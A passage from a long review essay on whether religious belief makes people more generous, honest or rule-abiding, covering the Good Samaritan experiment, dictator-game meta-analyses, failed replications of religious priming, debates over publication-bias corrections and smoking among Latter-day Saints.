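In the most famous study of religion and observed helping, *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) asked theology students at Princeton to prepare a brief talk. Half were to speak about careers open to seminary students, and half about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite pass by a man beaten by robbers and a foreigner stops to help. The experimenters then sent each student on a short walk to another building to give the talk. They told a third of the students to hurry because they were late, a third that the assistant was ready for them, and a third that they had a few minutes to spare (Duke Chronicle, 2014). On the way, each student came upon an actor playing a shabbily dressed man, slumped by the path and coughing.

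Students in a hurry were more likely to walk past the man in need. Christianity Today's *Students Ignored Needy to Preach Good Samaritan Sermon* reports that 90% of the "late" students walked past, and that several on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over him. The topic of the talk made no significant difference and, according to Xygalatas and Lang, neither did how religious the students were.

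Darley and Batson recruited 47 students, and their abstract gives results for 40. With three levels of hurry and two topics, that leaves six or seven students in each combination. A sample this small can reveal a large effect, such as that of hurry, but could easily miss a moderate effect of the parable. All the participants were theology students, so the experiment can't show whether religious people help more or less than others. Students who rushed past were also keeping an appointment with someone who was waiting for them. Even so, most of the students who thought they were a few minutes late didn't help a man who looked ill, although they were training for religious work.

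*Morality in everyday life* (2014), by Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues, surveyed 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada about moral conduct in their daily lives. The researchers signaled each participant's smartphone five times a day for three days, according to UIC Today's *Morality not tied to religious beliefs, study finds*. Each time, they asked about moral or immoral acts in the past hour that the participant had committed, experienced, witnessed or heard about, as *Some good news about everyday moral life* (2014) explains. Religious and nonreligious participants were equally likely to report having done something moral or immoral.

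This is still self-report, but as in the time diaries of church attendance, participants describe a short, recent period rather than what they usually do. The usual difference between religious and nonreligious people did not appear with this method, which suggests that self-image accounts for part of that difference. However, fifteen signals cover at most 15 hours of a person's life, so they would miss most large donations and most regular volunteering. Participants also decided for themselves what counted as a moral act, and a devout person with high standards might not think a small kindness worth mentioning.

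### Dividing money with a stranger

Economists and psychologists often measure generosity with the dictator game, in which an experimenter gives one person some money and that person decides how much, if any, to pass to a stranger who has no say. *Divine Prosociality* (Ruberto, 2024) pooled 39 dictator-game experiments with 11,724 participants. Religious people gave away 32.96% of their money on average, and nonreligious people gave 28.61%.

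Individuals within each group differed far more than the group averages did. The standard deviation, which measures how widely people differ from their group's average, was about 25 percentage points in each group, nearly six times the difference between the averages. Results also varied widely between experiments, some of which used imaginary money.

In 19 of the 39 experiments, the researchers reminded participants of religion, and Ruberto counted the people who received the reminder as religious. Those experiments address a different question, so only the other 20, which sorted people by their stated faith or attendance, are relevant here. In these 20, religious and nonreligious people differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation (0.248), equivalent to a correlation of about 0.12. This correlation is twice the one Kelly and colleagues give for measured behavior in general, but its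 margin of error runs from about 0.02 to 0.23, so the two results are compatible.

*Religious Pro-Sociality?* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and Neuman, 2014), a large single study, found similar results when 766 adults in the Spanish city of Granada played several games. People with no religion made more self-interested choices than people with a religious affiliation in both the dictator game and the ultimatum game, in which the stranger can refuse an offer and leave both players with nothing.

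Believers therefore seem to give strangers slightly more in these games, even though the experimenter usually hides the players' identities from each other. But the sums are small, so the difference may not hold when giving costs more.

### Honesty when nobody can check

Honesty is harder to observe than generosity because successful lies go undetected. Even people who know a person well may not notice a difference in honesty. Xygalatas and Lang describe a survey in which Saroglou and colleagues (2005) questioned 180 Belgian high school students and asked a sibling and a friend of each student to rate them too. All three sources described the more religious students as more altruistic. Religiosity had no significant link with honesty, defined as fairness, sincerity and humility.

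Some experiments get around the problem with games of chance in which players can cheat without anyone seeing. In the Random Allocation Game, a player has a pile of coins and two cups, each belonging to a different recipient. Before each roll of a two-colored die, the player silently picks a cup. The color rolled determines whether the coin goes into that cup or the other one. Nobody else knows which cup the player picked, so nobody can tell whether the player cheated on any one roll. But an honest player should put about half the coins in each cup over many rolls, so if a group of players consistently puts more than that in their own cups, some of them must be cheating.

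Hallin, Moche and colleagues (2024), in *Who is generous and to whom?*, summarize a 2019 study by Martin Lang and others that used this game and the dictator game. People who believed more strongly in moralizing gods, those who care how humans treat one another, allocated more to distant members of their own religion, whether the other recipient was the player or a local member of the same religion. According to Xygalatas and Lang, an earlier study across eight societies found a similar pattern among people who saw their gods as moralizing and punitive.

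These results fit the idea that belief itself can affect behavior, because the players could have cheated without risk from their neighbors. They also suggest that behavior depends on the kind of god a person believes in, which a question about attendance wouldn't measure. But the studies compared people with stronger and weaker beliefs of this kind, so they don't show that believers in general are more honest than nonbelievers. The people who benefited were also fellow believers, even if they lived far away.

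In *The origin and evolution of religious prosociality*, Norenzayan and Shariff (2008) reviewed experiments that measured both religiosity and actual behavior. They concluded that religious people behave more prosocially mainly when their reputation is at stake. This counts against the idea that religion acts as a governing goal, at least for the people in those experiments.

### Galen's critique and the replies

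In a 2012 review, Galen argued that the evidence for religious prosociality is mostly an illusion. He called the idea an example of the congruence fallacy, Chaves's term for the unfounded assumption that people act on their religious ideas. Saroglou summarizes and then answers Galen's case in *Is Religion Not Prosocial at All?*

Galen argues that religious people's accounts of their own kindness reflect a wish to look good. Friends and relatives may agree with those accounts, but they usually know who is religious and share the common stereotype that religious people are good. In experiments, believers may be generous to a stranger because they assume the stranger is a fellow believer. Galen thinks this happens easily in the United States, where people tend to assume that someone is Christian unless they hear otherwise. Where religion does seem to change behavior, he attributes the change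 to general psychological processes that could work just as well without religion.

He also objects to studies that group convinced atheists with people who are only slightly religious. If the devout and the convinced atheists were equally helpful, and people with weaker convictions were less so, a simple comparison of more and less religious people could make the effect of firm convictions look like an effect of religion.

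Saroglou agrees that religious people inflate their self-reports, but he sees this as a reason to be cautious about the size of the link, not to reject it. He replies that the raters in several studies were teachers, colleagues or outside observers, who probably knew little about the person's religion, and that the researchers had not told them the study was about religion. He adds that even nonbelievers think religious people are helpful, and suggests that they are probably right. This argument is weak, because a widely held stereotype can be wrong.

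Saroglou's best evidence comes from an experiment in Belgium, where only 43% of people said they believed in God. As psychology students left a laboratory one by one, an older student asked each of them to immediately spend 30 minutes filling in a questionnaire for her master's thesis. Half agreed, and the more religious students were more likely to do so. They had no particular reason to think she was religious, so favoritism toward fellow believers is an unlikely explanation. But they had answered questions about their own religion in the laboratory shortly before. Saroglou accepts that this may have brought religious norms to mind, in which case the same students might have refused on another day.

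Saroglou also compared the religiosity of people trained in different fields, using a survey of about 43,000 people in 23 European countries. On a seven-point scale, people trained in teaching averaged 3.41 and those in medicine or nursing 3.30, compared with 2.76 for engineering and 2.65 for science, mathematics or computing. Choosing a career is a far bigger commitment than giving away a few dollars. But these averages are not adjusted for gender, and women are more likely than men both to be religious and to go into teaching or nursing.

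The psychologist David Myers (2012) raises the problem of separating gender from religiosity in *Reflections on Religious Belief and Prosociality*, his reply to Galen. He lists ten points of agreement with Galen and then asks eight questions, including whether giving and volunteering within one's own group shouldn't count as prosocial too. He also asks whether a religion's norms, and the social support its members give each other, are part of religion itself rather than a rival explanation for its effects.

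Galen and Myers disagree partly about what "religion" includes. Suppose a man visits the sick every week because his congregation schedules the visits and expects him to make them. Someone who counts the congregation as part of religion would say that religion has changed his behavior, while someone looking for an effect unique to religious belief would reply that a close-knit club could have done the same. Both can be right. But if he would stop visiting once the schedule ended, his conduct depends more on the community than on any goal of his own.

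### Who receives the help

Religious people's willingness to help depends heavily on who needs help. Saroglou describes studies that gave students the same imaginary situations but varied the person in need. Among Belgian students, religiosity correlated at 0.38 with willingness to help relatives and acquaintances, and at -0.01 with willingness to help strangers. Among Polish students, the correlations were 0.46 for friends and 0.03 for strangers. A correlation of 0.46 would put 73% of the more religious half of students in the more helpful half, compared with 27% of the less religious half. More religious Polish students were also more willing to help someone pass an exam, except when that person was a feminist.

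These students were saying what they would do, and the correlations for friends are much larger than any that researchers have found for measured behavior. Some of the students may have been describing the friend they would like to be. But Saroglou fairly replies to Galen that if religious people only wanted to look generous, they could have claimed they would help strangers too, since they didn't have to act on their answers.

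Goldner, Zamir and colleagues (2025) tested the same question with real donations in a door-to-door fundraising experiment in Jerusalem, reported in *The Intergroup and Contextual Determinants of Real-World Religious Donations*. Religious residents were more likely than secular residents to donate and to be hospitable to the fundraisers. But they were more inclined to give to religious fundraisers than to secular ones, although both shared their religious affiliation. They evidently defined their group by how religious a person was, as well as by which religion the person belonged to.

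This experiment is some of the better evidence that religious people are more generous outside the laboratory, because the residents were at home and gave their own money. But a fundraiser was standing at the door, so the experiment does not completely remove the influence of an audience.

Elsewhere the results are mixed. Kelly mentions a study of Latter-day Saints in which religiosity predicted prosocial behavior more strongly in Utah, where a stranger is likely to belong to their church, than in Oregon, where that is unlikely. But Hallin and colleagues cite experiments in which Christians were more generous than atheists and gave about as much to an atheist as to a fellow Christian. In a field experiment in China, Muslims favored their own group, while Christians and Buddhists showed no clear preference, according to *Helping Across Boundaries*.

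Hallin and colleagues ran their own study with 1,719 people in Sweden, the United States, Egypt and Lebanon to compare giving with and without information about the recipient's religion. In Sweden, 398 participants each played six rounds, dividing an imaginary 100 kronor, about ten dollars, between themselves and three strangers. In most rounds they learned something trivial about the strangers, such as a hobby or favorite kind of film. In one round they learned that the strangers were a Christian, a Muslim and an atheist, and in another that they were a socialist, a liberal and a conservative. The table shows the average number of kronor participants gave to the stranger from their own group and to whichever of the other two they treated better.

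| Participants | To their own group | To the better-treated of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Christians | 41 | 16 |
| Muslims | 52 | 18 |
| Atheists | 34 | 14 |
| Socialists | 36 | 16 |
| Liberals | 28 | 19 |
| Conservatives | 27 | 16 |

Every group favored its own members, including the atheists and all three political groups. Such favoritism is therefore common human behavior, and Galen's point about in-group giving applies to nonbelievers too. The Muslim figures come from only 28 people, but Muslims in the larger American sample also gave more to their own group than Christians and atheists gave to theirs.

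Religious people in the Swedish study gave more in total than atheists only when they were shown the strangers' religion. In that case, religious people gave 71 kronor and atheists 61. When participants did not know the strangers' religion, religious people gave 64 kronor, agnostics 66 and atheists 62, differences small enough to be due to chance. The money was imaginary, so generosity cost nothing, and participants may have guessed what the researchers were interested in, although the researchers excluded anyone who said so. Xygalatas and Lang describe a similar result from an online appeal for donations to charity, where religious people responded more generously than others on Sundays and no differently during the rest of the week.

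## Do reminders of God change what people do?

Religious people responded more generously than others to one online charity appeal on Sundays, but no differently on other days. Their beliefs presumably stayed the same all week, but religion may have been more on their minds on Sundays. Psychologists study this possibility with religious priming, in which they remind people of religion, openly or without their noticing, and see whether it changes their behavior.

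Most studies of generosity and honesty compare religious people with nonreligious people, so selection could explain their results. In a priming experiment, researchers randomly choose which participants to remind of God. With enough participants, both groups will contain about the same mix of believers and atheists, and of generous and selfish people. If the reminded group then gives clearly more, selection can't explain the difference.

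Priming is limited because it tests the effect of a passing thought, not of decades of worship. A reminder should change believers' conduct a good deal if religion is a local identity, meaning one that influences people only when something brings it to mind, but should add little if religion is a governing goal that believers already act on. So reminders that do nothing would count against a local identity at least as much as against a governing goal.

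### Ten coins and ten sentences

Shariff and Norenzayan, two psychologists at the University of British Columbia, published the best-known experiments of this kind in *God Is Watching You* (2007). They recruited 50 students and put each in a private room. Half the students got ten sets of five jumbled words and had to drop one word from each set and arrange the other four into a sentence, so "dessert divine was fork the" became "the dessert was divine". Five of the ten sentences contained a religious word: spirit, divine, God, sacred or prophet. The other half did no puzzle.

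Each student then played a dictator game with ten one-dollar coins. The researchers assured the students that the other player, who was really an assistant, would not know who they were.

The second experiment used 75 residents of Vancouver, whose average age was 44. Unscrambling words might itself have made a difference in the first experiment, so this time everyone did a puzzle. One group got the religious words and another got neutral ones. The table shows how much people left for the stranger.

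| Group | Average amount left | Left nothing | Left exactly $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no puzzle | $1.84 | 36% | 12% |
| Students, religious words | $4.22 | 16% | 52% |
| Residents, neutral words | $2.56 | 40% | 28% |
| Residents, religious words | $4.56 | 12% | 44% |

In both experiments, people who had not seen the religious words most often left nothing, while those who had seen them most often left exactly half. Hardly anyone seemed to notice the reminder. When the researchers asked the residents what the study was about, only three of the original 78 mentioned a link between religion and generosity. Those three had not seen the religious words, and the researchers excluded them from the results.

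A third group of residents unscrambled sentences containing the words civic, jury, court, police and contract. They left $4.44, almost as much as the people who had seen the religious words. So even taken at face value, the experiment doesn't show that thoughts of God make people much more generous than thoughts of the law do.

The results for atheists were inconsistent. Among the students, the religious words raised atheists' giving by $2.95 and believers' giving by $1.88. Among the residents, the words had no significant effect on atheists. Shariff and Norenzayan suggested that the results differed because they had defined atheism more strictly the second time, counting only people who scored low on belief in God and also called themselves atheist or agnostic. But each group had only about 25 people, and even fewer atheists, so chance could easily explain the difference.

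The effect was also suspiciously large. The five religious words in the puzzle raised giving by 1.07 standard deviations among the students and 0.71 among the residents. These effects are roughly three to four times the difference between religious and nonreligious people in the dictator games that Ruberto pooled, which was about a quarter of a standard deviation. When groups are this small, only a large difference is statistically significant, so a small experiment that finds a significant effect is likely to overestimate its size.

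Shariff and Norenzayan describe an earlier test of whether thoughts of an unseen watcher affect behavior. Jesse Bering and colleagues casually told some college students that someone had seen the ghost of a dead graduate student in the testing room. These students were less willing to cheat on a computer task than students who weren't told about a ghost. But a ghost story is an explicit reminder, and a student alone in a supposedly haunted room may behave cautiously for reasons that have little to do with religion or morality.

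### Repeating the experiment

Other researchers had cited the 2007 paper more than 1,000 times by 2018, and many used the same word puzzle. *The effects of implicit religious primes on dictator game allocations* (Gomes and McCullough, 2015) reports a preregistered replication with 650 people, compared with 50 and 75 in the original experiments. In a preregistered replication, researchers repeat an earlier study after publicly committing to a method and analysis, which stops them from changing the analysis once they have seen the results.

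*Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* (Billingsley, Gomes and McCullough, 2018) reports that reading religious words had no significant effect on how much people gave. People who unscrambled religious sentences gave an average of $4.28, and people who unscrambled neutral ones gave $4.49.

Shariff and Norenzayan replied that the participants had been too generous to begin with. People who got no religious reminder gave away between 14% and 33% of their money in the five earlier experiments, but 45% in the replication. If a religious reminder works by making people less selfish, it may have little effect on people who already give almost half.

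This is a reasonable objection, but 45% was only the average. The standard deviation was about $3.50, so some participants must have given much less than half. The reminder could have made those people more generous even if it had no effect on the others.

Billingsley and colleagues designed two more preregistered experiments to answer the objection. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so participants never met the researchers or each other. Of the 1,909 people who took part, about 1,500 remained after the researchers excluded those who were too inattentive or guessed the purpose. In the first experiment, participants divided a dollar. Those without a religious reminder gave 28% of it, well within the range that Shariff and Norenzayan considered suitable.

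The second experiment made selfishness easier. The participant and a stranger each started with 50 cents, and the participant got an extra 50 cents. The participant could give the stranger some or all of the extra money, or take up to 50 cents from the stranger. Without a religious reminder, the average participant took a little, so there was plenty of room for a reminder to make people more generous.

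The word puzzle did not make people more generous in either experiment. In the first, people who unscrambled religious sentences gave 26 cents, and those who unscrambled neutral ones gave 27. In the second, people given religious sentences took an average of 7.5 cents from the stranger, and those given neutral ones took about 5. The results were at least six times as likely if the hidden reminder had no effect as if it worked. Religious participants did not respond to the puzzle either.

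Yet religious participants gave more than nonreligious participants in both experiments, whichever reminder they got. The gap was 8.6 cents in the first experiment and 7 cents in the second, or 0.30 and 0.22 standard deviations, which is close to what Ruberto found. This is evidence against the idea that believers are generous only when something brings religion to mind, since the gap would then have been small without a reminder and larger with one. The result fits the idea of religion as a governing goal, but it fits selection just as well.

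A 2017 experiment by Miyatake and Higuchi with Japanese college students also failed to replicate the original result. FORRT's *God Is Watching You*, an entry in an online register of replications, records both this experiment and the one by Gomes and McCullough as failures. The Japanese result is weaker evidence against the original claim, because words such as "God" and "prophet" may have different associations for Japanese students than for Canadians.

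Billingsley and colleagues then pooled all nine experiments they could find that had tested hidden religious reminders with the dictator game. The average effect was 0.21 standard deviations, but the margin of error ran from -0.09 to 0.52, so the true effect could be zero. In the three preregistered experiments, the average was -0.07, slightly opposite to the predicted direction. These three are the best evidence on the word puzzle, but they all came from one research group, so a large test by a different group would make the conclusion firmer.

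### Risk-taking and the Ten Commandments

Psychologists have used religious reminders to study many behaviors besides generosity. In 2015, Kupor, Laurin and Levav reported nine experiments on whether reminders of God make people more willing to take risks that have nothing to do with morality. They expected so because they thought people who have God in mind feel protected. All nine experiments gave statistically significant results in the expected direction.

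Two large preregistered replications, with 1,104 people between them, found no such effect. When the researchers combined their results with those of the two experiments they had repeated, the evidence still favored no effect by about 11 to 1. The nine positive results in a row may be weaker support for the idea than they seemed. Experiments of modest size should sometimes miss a real effect by chance, so a run with no failures may mean that some results went unreported.

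The result of a famous experiment on cheating also failed to replicate. Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008), in *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, asked students to write down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could or ten books they had read in high school. The students then had a few minutes to search grids of numbers for pairs that added up to ten, with a chance to earn money for each grid they solved. Some students handed in their work for checking. Others kept it and reported how many grids they had solved, so they could exaggerate without anyone knowing.

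Among students who could cheat, those who had recalled the Ten Commandments reported solving about 1.45 fewer grids than those who had recalled books, and about as many as students whose work the researchers checked. The researchers concluded that thinking about moral rules had stopped the cheating. They argued that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest, and that a moral reminder makes it harder to do both.

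In 2018, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published 25 replications of the experiment, each from a different laboratory and all following one preregistered plan. Their main analysis covered 19 laboratories and 4,674 people. Among participants who could cheat, those who had recalled the Ten Commandments reported solving 0.11 more grids than those who had recalled books. This difference was in the opposite direction from the original and small enough to be due to chance.

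The word puzzle might have failed because its reminder was too faint, but that can hardly explain this failure, since nobody can write down the Ten Commandments without thinking about religion. However, the laboratories did not set out to recruit devout people, and the Commandments may have little authority for a student who doesn't believe in them. The replication therefore leaves open whether an obvious reminder affects believers.

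### Why two corrections gave opposite answers

Before most of these replications appeared, Shariff and three colleagues combined 92 priming experiments in a meta-analysis. Religious reminders had an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations across all kinds of behavior and attitudes, and 0.27 in the 25 experiments on helping, sharing and other prosocial behavior.

Such averages can be misleading because of publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones. Suppose 20 laboratories test a reminder that does nothing. One or two of the experiments may appear to show an effect by chance. If only those are published, anyone who pools them will conclude that the reminder works.

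Shariff and colleagues adjusted for this with a method called trim and fill, which adds imaginary experiments where small experiments with weak results seem to be missing. This reduced the effect on prosocial behavior to 0.18 standard deviations. In a dictator game like the one in the 650-person replication, where the standard deviation was about $3.50, that would be roughly 60 cents out of ten dollars. Shariff and colleagues also found that reminders affected religious people but had no clear effect on nonreligious people.

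van Elk, Matzke and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analyses are no substitute for registered replications*, objected that trim and fill assumes researchers hold back results because the effects are small. In practice, they argued, results usually go unpublished because they are not statistically significant. They reanalyzed the same experiments with two other corrections, which gave opposite answers.

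The simpler correction, PET-PEESE, uses the relationship between experiments' results and their precision. Small experiments are less precise than large ones, so their results can land far above or below the true effect. Without publication bias, those results should scatter evenly around the same average as the results of large experiments. But if journals favor significant results, a small experiment will usually be published only if its effect is large, so published effects will be larger in smaller experiments. PET-PEESE fits a line to this pattern and extends it to an imaginary experiment with perfect precision, where the line gives an estimate of the true effect.

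The effect of religious reminders disappeared under this method. The estimate was -0.002 for all 92 experiments and -0.17 for the 25 on prosocial behavior, though the margin of error for the second estimate included zero.

PET-PEESE assumes that small experiments find larger effects only because of bias. But their reminders could also be stronger. A researcher with 40 participants, for example, may be able to meet each of them and use a more vivid reminder, while a researcher with 1,000 may have to rely on a web page. If stronger reminders did produce larger effects, PET-PEESE would treat part of the real effect as bias and correct for too much.

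The other correction, called Bayesian bias correction, starts with several accounts of how journals select results. In one, journals publish nonsignificant results less often than significant ones but still publish some. The method pairs each account with two possibilities, that religious reminders work and that they don't. It then averages the estimates from all the combinations, giving more weight to those that better explain the published results.

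Across all 92 experiments, this analysis found very strong evidence of a real effect and estimated its size at about 0.3. It also found evidence of publication bias, but too little bias to account for the results. Its main weakness is the assumption that every experiment measures an effect of the same true size, which is hard to believe because the experiments used different reminders and measured different outcomes.

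| Method | All 92 experiments | 25 on prosocial behavior | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.40 | 0.27 | The published and collected results are a fair sample |
| Trim and fill | not given here | 0.18 | Researchers hold back results with small effects |
| PET-PEESE | 0.00 | -0.17 | Small experiments show larger effects only because of bias |
| Bayesian bias correction | about 0.3 | a real effect | All experiments share one true effect size |

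Most of the reanalysis team preferred the Bayesian method, under which the effect remained, but still did not consider the effect proven. No correction can fully account for what researchers do before they submit their work, which can include stopping data collection as soon as the result looks good, dropping participants who don't fit, or reporting only the outcomes that changed. A meta-analysis of such experiments carries over their errors.

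van Elk and colleagues also found 14 unpublished manuscripts on religious priming that the meta-analysis had left out. Four supported the effect, two found nothing, and eight had mixed results, such as an effect only among men. In addition, many of the 92 experiments had results that only just cleared the bar for significance, which is unlikely to happen so often by chance.

They called for large preregistered replications instead of more arguments about corrections. They calculated that an experiment needs 766 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.18. The two experiments that started the field had 125 participants in total. By this standard, most of the studies were too small to detect the effect reliably, and the large replications since then have mostly found no effect. For hidden reminders in the dictator game, the most pessimistic correction turned out to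 be more accurate.

### Asking people to think about God

Open reminders have done somewhat better than hidden ones. They are also closer to what religions do, since sermons, prayers and grace before meals are openly religious. The two online experiments by Billingsley and colleagues tested an open reminder alongside the word puzzle. Some participants spent five minutes writing about their beliefs and feelings about God and their religion or, if they were not religious, about what the idea of God meant to them. Others wrote about the things they had at home.

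Religious participants who had written about God gave about 6 cents more than those who had written about their belongings. The difference was 0.20 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.21 in the other. Neither result was statistically significant alone, but Billingsley and colleagues combined them and concluded that open reminders have a small, reliable effect on religious people. They found little sign of an effect on nonreligious people.

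The combined estimate's very narrow margin of error, from 0.14 to 0.27, makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The margin is narrow because the method judged uncertainty by how much the two results differed, and they happened to be almost identical. Combining the margins of error of the two experiments instead gives a range of about -0.02 to 0.43, which includes zero.

Participants also dropped out unevenly. In the first experiment, 152 people remained in the group that wrote about their belongings and 88 in the group that wrote about God. In the second, the figures were 148 and 103. Random assignment rules out selection effects only if the groups stay comparable. If less patient or less generous people were more likely to abandon the essay about God, those who finished it would look more generous even if the essay had no effect.

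Pasek, Shackleford and colleagues (2023) ran the largest set of experiments on open reminders, reported in *Thinking About God Encourages Prosociality Toward Religious Outgroups*. The eight preregistered experiments included 4,753 religious adults: Christians, Hindus and Muslims in Fiji, Christians in the United States, Jews in Israel and Muslims in the West Bank. Almost three quarters were Americans who took part online. Nearly all the participants believed in a god who cares how people treat one another.

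Each participant played several rounds of a dictator game, dividing real money with a different stranger each time. The researchers randomly assigned participants to play only with members of their own group or only with members of another group. Israeli Jews in the second condition, for example, divided money with Palestinian Muslims. The researchers asked participants to think carefully before deciding in the early rounds, and to think about God in the later rounds.

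Thinking about God raised the average participant's giving by 11%, or 4.17 percentage points, from about 38% of the money available to about 42%. The increase was the same whether the stranger receiving the money belonged to the participant's own group or another. The researchers had disagreed about this beforehand, and some expected thoughts of God to make people kinder only to fellow believers. That is a common view of how religion works, and it fits the favoritism that many studies have found.

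Selection can't explain the increase, because the researchers compared the same people across rounds. But the order of the rounds might, because the rounds about God always came last. Pasek and colleagues chose this order because people who had already thought about God might keep doing so in later rounds, which would spoil the comparison. However, people may give more in later rounds for other reasons, such as guilt about having kept most of the money earlier. Without a group that played the same number of rounds and never heard about God, the experiments cannot fully separate the effect of thinking about God from the effect of playing more rounds.

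Participants could also guess what the researchers hoped to see. Someone told to think about God just before deciding how much to give a stranger may well conclude that a religious person is supposed to be generous. They give real money, which is different from exaggerating in a survey, but they may give it to look good to the researchers or to avoid feeling like a hypocrite in front of them. Neither motive would apply to someone alone with a collection box.

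A follow-up in Fiji tested whether the effect holds despite hostility between groups. Pasek, Lehner and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking about God encourages intergroup prosociality even when conflict is salient*, studied 324 indigenous Christians and 280 Hindus of Indian descent. They randomly chose some participants to think about conflict between the groups before dividing money with someone from another group. Those participants gave less. But when participants considered what God would prefer, they gave more, and the increase was about the same whether or not they had thought about conflict.

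Asking believers what God would prefer is a more specific reminder than asking them to think about God, because it points them to a standard and asks them to use it in making a decision. On McCullough and Willoughby's account, self-control requires a clear standard, so this question should work better than a vague religious association. The word puzzle used the word "divine" in a sentence about a dessert, which gave people no standard to apply.

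Some psychologists have argued that the choice of word matters even in hidden reminders. *A Puzzle Unsolved* describes experiments by Preston and Ritter in which people reminded of "religion" were more generous and cooperative toward members of their own group, while people reminded of "God" were more generous toward outsiders. The proposed reason is that religion suggests a community, and God suggests someone with authority over everyone. *A Puzzle Unsolved* tested for a similar split in attitudes toward other groups and found none. Because it measured attitudes and not gifts, this result does not directly contradict Preston and Ritter's finding, but it gives little reason to rely on that finding.

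Giving away a few coins is also a limited test of how believers treat outsiders. *In their God we trust* (2025) points out that a person may think God wants them to be generous to another group and still refuse to cooperate with it, if they believe its religion makes its members untrustworthy. Such distrust matters a great deal in trade or politics, but not in a dictator game, where the stranger makes no decisions.

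### Sundays and the call to prayer

Religious people get most of their reminders of God outside the laboratory, from church services, holidays or the call to prayer. *(When) Are Religious People Nicer?*, a 2010 study by Deepak Malhotra of Harvard Business School, found that an appeal to charity worked better on Sundays. Malhotra studied online auctions that raised money for secular causes. Bidders who had been outbid received a message encouraging them to bid again. Some messages appealed to charity and others to the bidder's competitive spirit.

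The difference on days of worship appeared only with the charitable message. If the cause were simply that religious people had more free time for auctions on Sundays, they should have responded more to both messages.

But the study did not randomly assign people to attend church. Bidders who attend worship on Sunday may also spend the day with family or hear an appeal for money that morning. Either could put them in a charitable mood, so the study can't show that thoughts of God were responsible. It does show the effect in ordinary life, with people spending their own money on causes unrelated to their congregation.

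The Islamic call to prayer offers a better natural reminder, because it sounds five times a day at times that listeners don't choose. In a field experiment reported in *Is the call to prayer a call to cooperate?* (2015), Erik Duhaime offered shopkeepers in the old city of Marrakech a choice between keeping money and giving a larger amount to charity. Shopkeepers who chose while the call was audible were more generous than those who chose at other times.

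The shopkeepers were at work, where piety and profit can conflict, and the call to worship was part of an ordinary day. However, a researcher was standing in front of them, and other people in the street could hear the call too. A shopkeeper might worry more about seeming greedy just after the call because everyone nearby had also heard it.

In *A Call to Honesty* (2014), Mark Aveyard compared hidden and audible religious reminders among Middle Eastern participants, who took a math test on which they could cheat for money. Religious words hidden in an Arabic sentence puzzle made no difference to their honesty. In a second experiment, 68% of participants who heard a recording of the call to prayer were honest, compared with 53% of those who did not. The difference is sizable, but it comes from a single modest-sized experiment, and given the field's history, it seems wise to wait for a larger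 one.

People can behave better during a reminder of God without behaving better overall. For example, two towns might each buy 70 bottles of whisky a week, one buying 10 every day and the other buying 4 on Sunday and 11 on each of the other days. Someone who visited only on Sunday would think the second town drank less than half as much as the first, when its residents had just moved their purchases to other days.

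Benjamin Edelman found a pattern of this kind in *Red Light States* (2009), which used credit card subscription records from a large American seller of online pornography. He used subscribers' postal codes to compare areas where more or fewer people said they regularly attended religious services. In areas with more churchgoers, a smaller share of subscriptions started on Sundays. A 1% increase in attendance went with a drop of about 0.1% in Sunday subscriptions. But total subscriptions in these areas did not differ significantly from those elsewhere.

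Edelman suggested that churchgoers were shifting their purchases to other days, but other explanations are possible. He knew where subscribers lived but not whether they were religious, so he could not tell whether the churchgoers in an area were the people buying. People who spend Sunday at church and with relatives have less time alone at a computer, so they would buy less of many things that day. And a subscription lasts for weeks, so the day it starts is weak evidence of when someone uses it.

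In the auctions, by contrast, Sunday appears to have added to religious bidders' generosity. If they had merely moved their generosity to Sunday from other days, they should have responded less than nonreligious bidders during the rest of the week, but they responded about equally. However, Malhotra saw only their bids in these auctions. A person who bid an extra 20 dollars on Sunday may have put 20 dollars less in a collection tin on Tuesday.

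The effect of the call to prayer is even harder to judge, because each shopkeeper made only one decision. Hearing the call might make a man more generous for a few minutes, or it might lead him to give earlier what he would have given that evening anyway. To tell the difference, researchers would need to record the same people's giving over several weeks, including hours without a reminder. The effect of a religious rule that applies every day, such as a ban on alcohol or pork, is easier to test, because a believer who only moves a forbidden purchase from Sunday to Monday still breaks the rule.

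## Which religious rules about food, drink, contraception and crime do believers keep?

Rules against smoking are especially easy to check because smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, and death records include lung cancer deaths even among people who denied smoking. Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, have therefore paid close attention to two American churches with strict rules about health. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints tells its members to avoid tobacco, alcohol, coffee and tea. The Seventh-day Adventist Church, a Protestant denomination, forbids tobacco and alcohol and recommends a vegetarian diet.

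### Tobacco in Utah and California

About 70% of people in Utah are Latter-day Saints, so researchers can compare them with neighbors who live in the same towns under the same laws. *Life Expectancy among LDS and Non-LDS in Utah* (Merrill, 2004) reports that 9.2% of Latter-day Saint men smoked, compared with 24.5% of other men. Among women, the figures were 4.1% and 23.1%. Fewer than 1% of members who went to church every week smoked. But the members who did smoke had about as many cigarettes a day as other smokers, so the church's rule against smoking seems either to stop people smoking altogether or to have little effect on them.

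These rates come from surveys, and Latter-day Saints have a reason to deny smoking. As a check on the surveys, Merrill's data on deaths match Utah's death records for 1994 to 1998 with the church's membership records. Latter-day Saints made up 64% of the men who died and 68% of the women. If they had smoked as much as their neighbors, they should have made up roughly the same shares of the people who died of lung cancer. Among white Utahns, they made up 51% of the men who died of lung cancer (584 of 1,138) and 49% of the women (329 of 677). The church creates a membership record for every child born into a member family, so these totals probably include many people who no longer practiced the religion. The difference between practicing members and their neighbors is likely larger.

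*Health Practices and Cancer Mortality among Active California Mormons* (Enstrom, 1998) studied more committed members: high priests and their wives. High priests hold the highest rank in the church's lay priesthood, and many serve as unpaid local leaders. In 1979 the church mailed questionnaires to about 12,000 households of high priests in California, and 5,231 high priests and 4,613 wives replied. They reported using essentially no tobacco, alcohol or caffeine.

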